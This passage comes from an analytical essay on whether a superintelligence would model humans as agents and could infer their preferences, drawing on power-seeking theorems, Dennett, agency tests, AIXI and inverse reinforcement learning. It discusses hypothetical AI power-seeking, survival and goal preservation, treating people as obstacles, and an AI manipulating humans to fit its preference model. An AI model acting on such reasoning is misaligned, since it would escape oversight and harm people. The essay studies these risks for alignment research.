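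Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the thesis with a system that maximises expected utility but has random final goals. Every outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers, and we know in advance only that it is not indifferent between all of them. Its power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option allows everything another does and more, the system is more likely to choose the first. If that option extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, the system is practically certain to choose it.

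Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a system that no longer exists has only one option left. So does information that a system can get without giving anything up, because the system can always ignore it and act as it would have done, so the information can't reduce its options. This part of the thesis bears most directly on whether a superintelligence would know about people. It gives a system with almost any final goal a reason to find out about them if doing so takes few resources, as the paperclip machine had with its neighbour.

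Most real choices open some options and close others, and then the thesis may predict nothing. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power would work for every random system. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first choice lets the system rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. A system that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first, because it can rule the disaster out. A system that wants only one outcome prefers the second, since 1/4 is better than 1/9. Without knowing which kind of system is more common, nobody can say which choice a system is more likely to make.

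Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about a system with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it chooses. Seeking power might not be worthwhile for a system with many powerful rivals. He adds that one person's power does not always reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and all of them would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, they compete for power over the outcome.

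Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He objects that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his own aims, but he is not going to spend his life trying to get it. In another of his examples, a superintelligence called Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and developing new technology first would delay the milk. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates the claim that a goal is useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it.

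Gallow also gives Sia random desires. In a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, and under an extra assumption about how the desires are distributed, Sia leans towards the option that leaves least to chance. This bias need not be large. In his example, the probabilities of choosing the three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. In a series of decisions, Sia also tends to choose paths that offer more choices later. In many simple cases it is more likely than not to preserve its desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires this.

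Gallow doubts that these biases make Sia likely to exterminate humanity. A plan to get rid of people might leave a great deal to chance, because its success would depend on how they responded. A future without people might offer fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on you. People might threaten some of Sia's desires and help with others. He concludes that the thesis is "mostly false" but contains "grains of truth". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying every competitor, because it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

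Gallow's objections are strong against the claim that a superintelligence would probably act against people, but much weaker against the claim that it would have to model them. Sia can't know whether getting rid of people is a gamble without some idea of how they would respond. Even the quart of milk requires an open shop and a person waiting at the right address. People belong in Sia's model if they change the consequences of its options, whether for better or worse.

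### How long it could fail to notice

Some very intelligent systems could remain unaware of people indefinitely. A system that searches for proofs on a fixed set of computers, and is scored only on those proofs, gains nothing from modeling the people who pay for its electricity. It could work until the end of the project without ever representing the possibility that they might unplug it. A system on Earth with only immediate goals could be equally unaware of people, though it is hard to see how it would do anything ambitious.

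A superintelligence that pursued a large goal on Earth for years would be much less likely to remain ignorant of people. The theorems don't strictly cover this case, since it would see only part of a changing environment, but the reasoning behind them applies wherever people regularly affect its results. If none of its internal variables changed with what people did, it would keep misjudging prices, deliveries and power supplies, and would do worse than a system that tracked people's actions. Many of the tasks at which a superintelligence would beat the best humans, such as negotiating a contract, also require predictions about people. It might not know enough to make them when it started work, but it could learn quickly.

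It could still be wrong about people in ways that mattered. Its model could omit a human action that it had never encountered and that had never affected its score, such as the first attempt to shut it down, because the theorem allows a model to leave out rare events of this kind. Its model of people might also be very crude at first, with variables for labour costs and how often officials refuse permission, but none for what the workers or officials want.

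If the system ever came close to absolute power, people would affect its results less and less, and it might need to represent them only as the road crew represented the ants, as a quantity of material along the route. But before then, it would probably have had to deal with people for as long as they could still stop it. It might later discard what it had learned about them if it were short of capacity, but otherwise it would gain nothing by doing so.

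## Whether a better predictor would see humans as agents

A superintelligence that had to model people might still model all human life the way traffic planners model cars on a motorway, without ever needing the idea that people believe and want things.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do. To take the physical stance, you work out what the thing consists of and what is acting on it, and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this on a small scale when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. To take the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone has pumped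 the clock full of liquid helium. To take the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance seldom singles out one action. A chess player who treats her opponent as rational can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen, but often no further. Dennett still holds that the strategy works on people almost all the time, and that anything it predicts reliably across a wide range of behaviour really has beliefs. The lectern in his lecture room doesn't qualify, because everyone could predict that it would stay where it is without attributing a desire to it.

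### Martians on Wall Street

Dennett reports an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who find us as simple as an engineer finds a thermostat. On Wall Street they see clouds of subatomic particles rather than brokers and bids, yet they can calculate days ahead what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without ever attributing a belief or a desire to anyone. Such a predictor is "Laplacean", after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle. If the Martians can do without our beliefs, perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't calculate that well.

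His first reply concerns a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, just as someone who doesn't realise that different spark plugs would work in an engine hasn't understood the engine.

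This reply shows that the pattern exists more convincingly than it shows that the Martians would use it. They could rerun the calculation with as many different finger movements as they liked and find each time that the market ends up the same. They would predict every case correctly without grouping the cases as "ordering 500 shares", so the grouping would not improve their predictions.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wants to make the pattern a requirement. He thinks we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe the behaviour fully with one stimulus and one movement. If an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, its movements may have nothing in common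 except that each was likely to bring it food. Stockbrokers meet this requirement and thermostats don't. Bennett would therefore like Dennett to drop the word "stance", because it suggests that we may take a stance towards anything we please. But he also thinks we use these concepts partly because they suit our interests and help us predict. The Martians don't need help predicting, and we don't know their interests.

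In Dennett's second reply, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. From her side of the call, it seems that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after working out much else, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success without these calculations looks like magic to him.

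An audience member in Oxford pointed out that a Martian who included the human in his calculations would have foreseen the human's prediction as well. Dennett answers that the Martian would still be baffled that such an isolated piece of machinery could produce a true sentence about the car. It isn't obvious that he would be, since he could trace both Mrs Gardner's words and the car's arrival back to the same events in the caller's brain, which would explain why the two matched on this occasion. The contest does show how little information the human needed. Half a telephone conversation was enough, whereas the Martian had to know the state of the particles for miles around.

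Dennett admits that the contest has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human is already treating that human as a being with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett therefore argues more generally, in his third reply, that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate can't avoid treating themselves and their fellows as agents, so they must have the concept of an agent.

Dennett allows that they might still fail to recognise us as agents, which is a large concession. The engineer who recorded the anthill as loose soil also had the concept of an agent, and no doubt applied it to colleagues but not to the ants. The reply also depends on what the system does. A single AI might have no others like it to communicate with. In a note, Dennett considers marvellous, invulnerable entities that don't communicate, predict or observe, and says he can't see why we would call them intelligent.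 A superintelligence would need the concept of an agent to negotiate or teach well, and if it had learned from human text, it would have encountered the concept on almost every page. Whether it applied the concept to us would depend on what it gained by doing so.

### What the agent description saves

No real system could calculate as the Martians do. A computer that occupies part of the world can't store the position of every particle in the world, so it has to leave things out. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to measure how much a shorter description saves.

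For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture of 900 dots might show five black bars on white, with some of the dots flipped at random. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send a short description of the bars and a list of the flipped dots. An efficient list takes about 70 bits if 9 dots are flipped and about 725 bits if 225 are. If half the dots are flipped, this method saves nothing.

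You can save more by leaving out the exceptions and accepting some errors. Dennett describes two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the simple pattern and accounts for frequent mistakes. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to do much more calculation. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer because he has time to place more bets.

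His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours that are on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule cell by cell can predict the grid perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that a pattern of about 10¹³ cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could also play chess. Dennett estimates that to predict its next move from the cells, you would have to follow a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly 10¹⁸ updates. If you realised it was playing chess, you could just look for White's best move.

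Planning makes the difference larger, because a system choosing the best of 1,000 plans has to predict the consequences of each. In the chess example, that would take 10²¹ updates. A limited predictor, even one far more powerful than we are, has a reason to prefer the description that takes less computation, because it can use what it saves for something else. A Laplacean predictor has no such reason, since its computation is unlimited.

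The agent description also covers cases that the system has never seen. Suppose the paperclip machine's model includes only a hand that throws the switch in the fuse box on half of the loud nights. This model fits all the machine's data and implies that a lock will end the power cuts. A model in which the neighbour wants to sleep and knows what is keeping him awake implies that he may try something else when he finds the lock, such as phoning the landlord or fetching a crowbar. To make the same predictions without representing what he wants, the machine would need a separate rule for each response.

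Limited computing power is a reason to use some short description of people, but there may be a better one than beliefs and desires. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find it. Dennett thinks this is possible but doubts that the extra accuracy would be worth the extra calculation. He also argues that two observers could have equally successful accounts of a woman's beliefs and still disagree about whether she will decide to kill herself. In his view, no deeper fact would show which account was right. So even a system that described us as agents might not attribute to us the beliefs we attribute to each other.

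List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that researchers in fields from economics to history still explain people as agents who make choices. If they gave this up, they would have to explain us the way physicists explain the diffusion of heat. He thinks many people will find Dennett's version too dependent on an interpreter, so he asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Researchers in these fields do have good reasons to view people that way. But their practice shows only that humans haven't found a better way to explain people, and a superintelligence would have far more capacity to search for one.

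### Would different minds find the same concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed in the early 2020s, many kinds of mind will learn the same concepts, including most of the ones people use. This is because only a small summary of what happens in one part of the world makes any difference far away, so different minds will learn the same summaries. When a stockbroker places an order, for example, the rest of the market is affected by which shares he orders and how many, but hardly at all by how he moves his fingers. If "agent" is a summary of this kind, most capable learners should arrive at it.

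Some experiments on neural networks support the general idea. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared which items different models treated as similar. Vision models that performed better resembled each other more closely. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely, despite having learned from text rather than images. But language and vision models reached an agreement of about 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers left open whether that was strong or weak agreement.

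Other experiments count against it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers rely partly on features that predict the right label but mean nothing to people. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that drew nearly the same pictures. Changing one connection in a network that people had evolved step by step on a website could open and close the mouth of the skull it drew. Similar changes to a network trained in the standard way to copy the finished picture tended to distort the skull in ways that made no sense. Two systems can therefore produce nearly the same output with very different internal workings.

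The evidence on both sides comes mostly from images and captions. Even if all good predictors shared our concept of a dog, they might not share our concept of an agent. Models that learn from human writing may also have picked up our concepts from that writing, so they are weak evidence of what a system would find by itself.

### Two tests for agency

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device reacts to its inputs by fixed responses, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. If both are equally likely at the start, then by Bayes' theorem

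odds that the system is an agent = P(its actions | agent) / P(its actions | device).

Their example is a walker on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. At each step it can go up, down, left or right. If the walker is a device, its next move depends on what is in front of it and on its last move, and the observer doesn't know its responses in advance. If it is an agent, it wants one of the four balloons and usually makes the best move towards that balloon, but makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

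Their formulas are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose an agent takes T steps, only one move is best each time, and it always makes that move. Averaged over all possible rates of mistakes, the probability of this is 1/(T + 1). The observer doesn't know which balloon it wants, so the figure falls to about 1/(4(T + 1)). For a device, each situation that it meets n times with the same response contributes a factor of

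6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

The table compares three invented walks of ten steps. In the first two, the walker is already moving along a corridor, with one balloon ahead and three behind. In the third, it circles in the open, with a distant balloon in each diagonal direction.

| Walk | Probability if an agent | Probability if a device | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along a corridor | 1 in 44 | 1 in 286 | 6.5 to 1 for an agent |
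| Along a corridor with four corners | 1 in 44 | 1 in 35,000 | about 800 to 1 for an agent |
| Round and round a small square | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 40,000 | about 65 to 1 for a device |

Corners make the device hypothesis less probable because a device would need a new response for each new situation, whereas one goal explains the whole route. A walker that circles moves away from every balloon about half the time, so four fixed responses explain its path better than a goal does.

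In one of the trials by Orseau and colleagues, a walker went straight to the magenta balloon. The odds were about 944 to 1 that it was an agent rather than a device (the natural logarithms of the two probabilities were −11.31 and −18.16). Another walker took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds were still about 98,000 to 1 for an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach. For a walker that moved at random, the odds were about 12 to 1 for a device.

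One walker headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the calculation favours a device over an agent by a factor of about a trillion. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals now and then, the calculation favoured an agent by a factor of several hundred trillion. People often change their minds, so a superintelligence that assumed agents never switch goals might classify us as complicated devices.

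The calculation also shows why computing power matters. An ideal reasoner of Solomonoff's kind would consider every program as a possible device. One of these programs can take any goal and work out the best actions, so describing any agent as a device adds only a small, fixed amount to the program's length. The distinction between agents and devices then makes little difference to the reasoner's predictions. It makes much more difference if the reasoner also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent if the reasoner doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning.

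Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look as if it were trying to stop the water. The method also struggles when a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, since no description can be much shorter than the decision itself. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

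In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. There is ice on the floor, and one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse learns this, an agent will switch to the left. It will also switch if they change the ice so that it usually slips the wrong way. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. (Working out people's goals is much harder.)

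People pass this test easily, since they usually change their behaviour when they learn that its consequences have changed, and an experimenter can just tell them. A thermostat fails because it carries on as before if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. But the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its training has stopped, although the training process is. So the test could count the people around a trained AI as agents without counting the AI.

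The result depends on which variables the observer includes. If nobody records the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal. The method identifies a human and a robot that share a goal as one agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model has separate variables for how the mouse decides, even though the models with and without those variables are essentially the same. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead.

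A superintelligence acting on a large scale would collect much of the evidence for such a test without trying to. It would keep changing the consequences of people's actions, by altering prices or closing roads, and would see people adapt. A model that treated their behaviour as fixed would make wrong predictions after each change.

### AIXI and its equals

AIXI, the theoretical agent built on Solomonoff induction, treats everything outside itself, including people, as one environment, with no separate category for agents. If a computer could in principle simulate human behaviour, some of the programs AIXI considers will predict us correctly. The shortest of them may well contain something that works like beliefs and desires, but AIXI doesn't need to identify that part as a person.

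AIXI has more trouble predicting another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if a Bayesian predictor gives the true hypothesis a starting weight of w, its total prediction loss is at most proportional to log(1/w). Even a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ keeps the loss finite however long the predictor runs, because the base-2 logarithm is then 1,000. There is no such guarantee when the weight is zero, and AIXI gives zero weight to any world that contains a second AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable.

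Kalai and Lehrer posed the general problem in 1993. A player can learn to predict its opponents if its beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to what the opponents actually do. It is difficult to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best responses for a player who is uncertain which strategies in the class its opponents are using. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other with certainty, whoever was about to lose would switch, and the other player's prediction would be wrong.

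*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general solution that corrects and extends a 2016 paper. The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random, with probabilities that make all the players' expectations consistent. In matching pennies, each player can then correctly expect the other to show heads half the time.

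Wyeth and colleagues use this oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. If the players know which game they are repeating, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game also end up close to one if they use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. A program can approximate these strategies through successive guesses that converge on them, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

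These results matter more for how a superintelligence would deal with a rival or a copy of itself than for how it would deal with us, because ordinary AIXI could already learn to predict people if we are computable. They also don't imply that it would have a category for agents. Wyeth and colleagues note that in the version with unknown games, a player's beliefs need not distinguish an opponent from the rest of the environment. An ideal player could therefore learn to play well against other minds without classifying anything as a mind. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the solution applies to "decoupled" agents, which treat their decisions as separate from the world they predict. This assumption fits AIXI better than an AI that runs on a computer inside that world, where other systems may be able to copy it or read its code.

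Like the Martians, AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it has no reason to save computation. A real system would have limited time to search for programs that predicted the man next door. It would probably take much longer to find one that simulates his brain than one that represents him as wanting to sleep.

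## Whether human interests can be read off human behaviour

The paperclip machine may now treat its neighbour as an agent, but it is only guessing that he wants to sleep. He might cut the power on the same nights if he were trying to write, or if he disliked machines.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with guesses of this kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step, and the system looks for the policy that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the policy and tries to recover the reward function. Economists do something similar when they infer preferences from what people buy.

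The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest model is that people always choose the best option. Suppose a canteen offers cake, fruit and soup, and a woman takes the cake every day. Then cake has the highest reward, but nothing shows whether she would rather have fruit or soup. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. The probability that she picks option a is proportional to

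exp(β × Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect after picking a, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1 and she takes cake 70 per cent of the time, fruit 20 per cent and soup 10 per cent, then cake beats fruit by ln(70/20), or about 1.25, and fruit beats soup by about 0.69. Her mistakes reveal the whole ranking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar contrast for people who are still learning what suits them. If the observer assumes only that their average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can generally recover their preferred action in each situation and nothing more.

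Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that, for several kinds of data, even an unlimited amount may fit many reward functions. Suppose the canteen also sells a surprise lunch, which is pie half the time and curry the other half, and we learn from the woman's choices that it is worth 6 to her. She may value pie and curry at 6 each, or pie at 12 and curry at 0, because only the average affects whether she orders the surprise lunch.

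This does no harm while the canteen stays as it is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people are Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all policies in the same order. But the guarantee fails if the consequences of actions change even slightly. The observer can't rule out that she values pie at 1,006 and curry at −994, which also average 6. With those values, the surprise lunch would be worth −14 if the chance of pie fell from 50 to 49 per cent. Skalse and Abate show that after any such change, the inferred reward function may be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. The same happens if the observer applies the inferred function with a different discount rate for future rewards. A superintelligence acting on a large scale would constantly change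 the consequences of actions.

But it could reduce this ambiguity by putting pie and curry side by side on the counter and seeing which she took. Watching people in more environments narrows the range of reward functions that could explain their behaviour, and a superintelligence might have records of billions of people in many different circumstances.

### A dieter eats cake

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's preferences can't be inferred from their behaviour without some assumption about how rational they are. For example, if a woman on a diet eats cake, she may prefer the cake to keeping to her diet, or she may be acting against her own preferences, and watching her can't settle which. The proof is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published in 2018.

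They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns it into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair fits her behaviour π if

p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and has to find p and R. The table gives three pairs that fit.

| Reading | Planner | Reward for eating the cake | Reward for leaving it | What would help her |
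|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and likes cake | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Bring cake |
| Anti-rational and dislikes cake | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keep cake away |
| No preference and a fixed habit | Eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes any difference |

Most people would choose a fourth reading, that she likes cake, wants even more to lose weight, and gives in when the cake is in front of her. As evidence, they might say that she never buys cake at the supermarket and has joined a slimming club, but every reading in the table also fits these facts. The first gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation, including joining the club. The second gives −1 for the same actions, and the third adds the club to her habits. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do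 in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to help her. An assistant's regret is the difference between the reward she gets from its plan and the most she could have got. Under either of the first two readings, the wrong choice about whether to bring cake loses her a whole point, so an assistant that decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of half a point. No other plan guarantees a smaller expected regret under both readings. More generally, for any plan, some reward function makes the assistant's regret at least half the maximum possible across all plans and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Everitt and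 colleagues.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner gives more weight to shorter programs, and Armstrong and Mindermann likewise measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They show that the three readings in the table are among the simplest pairs that fit.

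Among all the pairs that fit, sensible or not, one has the shortest program. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the woman's policy. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following the policy and 0 otherwise. Each of the three readings is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. This assumes a programming language that can briefly express basic operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers. The paper also sketches an argument that counting running time as well as length would not fix the method.

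Even if the observer found the sensible pair, reversing both parts would fit the behaviour equally well. A woman who pursues her goals with ordinary human weaknesses behaves exactly like one with the opposite goals and the opposite weaknesses. The program for the second woman needs only a couple of extra minus signs. A few bits can still matter in Solomonoff's scheme, but these depend on how the programmer chooses to write the program. An engineer who describes the woman as minimising a cost function may write the same program as one who thinks she seeks out what she dislikes, because "likes" and "dislikes" are labels that the observer adds to the program.

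Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much longer than the simplest pairs, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For instance, people offer more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant large number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair would have to include the size of each such bias. They add that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, despite centuries of work on human rationality.

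This part of the argument is weaker. A pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is complex too. If the woman's brain does contain something like goals and faulty ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain them as well. The pairs in the table would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Choosing the simplest pair might therefore select the sensible one, though the reversed pair would be almost as simple.

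One might also object that the same trick would ruin physics, since an empty starting state with laws that list everything that happens fits the history of the universe, yet physicists don't take this seriously. But physicists can test proposed laws on experiments that nobody has run. No such test can choose between pairs of planner and reward function, because every pair that fits already predicts what the woman would do in every situation. The pairs differ only over what would count as helping her.

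Different accounts of a person's interests can predict the same behaviour, so a superintelligence indifferent to people might never need to choose between them. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips needs to know whether earplugs would keep a neighbour away from its fuse box. A complete description of what the neighbour would do in every situation already includes the answer.

### What a superintelligence would have to go on

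People work out what others want every day, and *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* admits that this makes the impossibility result look theoretical. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we can do this because we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A system can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, but it could start with some.

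For example, it could assume that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward D days away by 1 + kD. Suppose k is 1, cake is worth 4 to the dieter, and the weight loss from refusing it is worth 10 but comes four days later. With the cake in front of her, she compares 4 with 10/5, or 2, and eats it. Ten days earlier she would have compared 4/11, about 0.36, with 10/15, about 0.67, and chosen the diet. This explains why she eats the cake and also goes to the slimming club, and it suggests that she values losing weight more. It doesn't settle whether her impatience is a fault in the planner or part of what she wants.

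A method that infers what people want from what they do can go wrong if it makes a wrong assumption about how they choose. According to Skalse and Abate, a method that assumes perfect choices is unreliable if people's choices are imperfect in any way. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still ranks policies correctly if its value for β is wrong, but not if people depart from the model in any other way. If it only has to find the best policy, people must still take the best action more often than any other. The dieter does not meet even this condition if refusing the cake would be better for her, since she takes it 70 per cent of the time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to the impatient kind of planner.

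A superintelligence could know every model of human behaviour that psychologists have proposed, and might invent better ones. It might also make its own model of us accurate by influencing us to fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of whether people can be led to express preferences in the way a model assumes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.)

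A superintelligence could also ask the dieter what she wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies only on those records has an error rate of at least a half in one of them. Reliable statements of preference can distinguish the two worlds, but an observer has to assume that they are reliable. Saying "I want to lose weight" is also behaviour, and on the anti-rational reading, the dieter does that against her wishes too. Even honest statements can vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

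Novels, court records and advice columns would be more useful to a superintelligence than individual statements, because in them people often explain one another's behaviour as greedy, weak-willed or mistaken. A system that learned from such text could probably predict what most people would say about the dieter, perhaps better than her friends could. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because those judgements are themselves behaviour that the system can learn to predict. It could then know what she wants in the ordinary human sense of "wants". A system that had never seen such text would have to discover how humans use the word. Either system would need some further reason to treat the human judgement as the right one.

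Knowledge of the brain could help us choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when that chance is above a half or below it. To do this, we would first have to work out what the parts of the algorithm represent, because they aren't labelled in the brain.

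Sometimes even a complete, labelled program is not enough to determine what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a button called X, and then to keep pressing a second button until the outsider presses X again. Pressing X might be like brain surgery that forces the agent to abandon what it wants, or like releasing it from a duty so that it can do what it wants. Or the agent may want different things before and after X is pressed. The program fits all three descriptions.

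Evolution explains why the dieter reaches for sugar, since a taste for it helped her ancestors survive when food was scarce. A superintelligence could presumably reconstruct this history in more detail than we can. It might also recognise many biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this approach assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They are not, since many people use contraception to avoid having children.

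### Which part of the dieter counts

Even people who know the dieter well may disagree about what she wants, because they have different views of what counts as part of her. Someone who counts the craving for cake as part of her would put it in her reward function, while someone who sees it as something that happens to her, like hiccups, would treat it as a fault in the planner.

Her wants could be her urge at four o'clock, or what she would say if someone asked her on the spot. They could also be what she would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with her sister, or everything that moves her, including motives she is unaware of. Another candidate is whatever she would conclude after years of reflection, though that might depend on whom she talked to first. A system that took the four o'clock urge to be the whole person might try to keep her forever at the moment of her first bite.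 It would be satisfying an agent's wants, but few people would say it was satisfying hers. (The same ambiguity is one reason to doubt that an AI's slight concern for humans would be good for us.)

She may have no preference on some questions. She might compare a job near her mother with a better job abroad and find neither option better overall, without finding them equally good. If she has to tick one on a questionnaire, her answer will look like a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies this problem in the data used to train language models.

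People's choices reveal little about their interests when the options take effort to understand, as with pensions. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) proposes adding bets to standard pricing and voting methods to recover what people would prefer if they were well informed, and finds that this is possible in some applications but not others. A superintelligence could study the options for them and explain what it found. That works for pensions but may fail for options that no human could understand.

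### What the ants would want

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers such options through invented memoirs of humans who serve ants. He sets aside whether anyone could make humans do this and asks what success would look like to the ants. He requires the humans to do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", not simply what humans think is good for ants.

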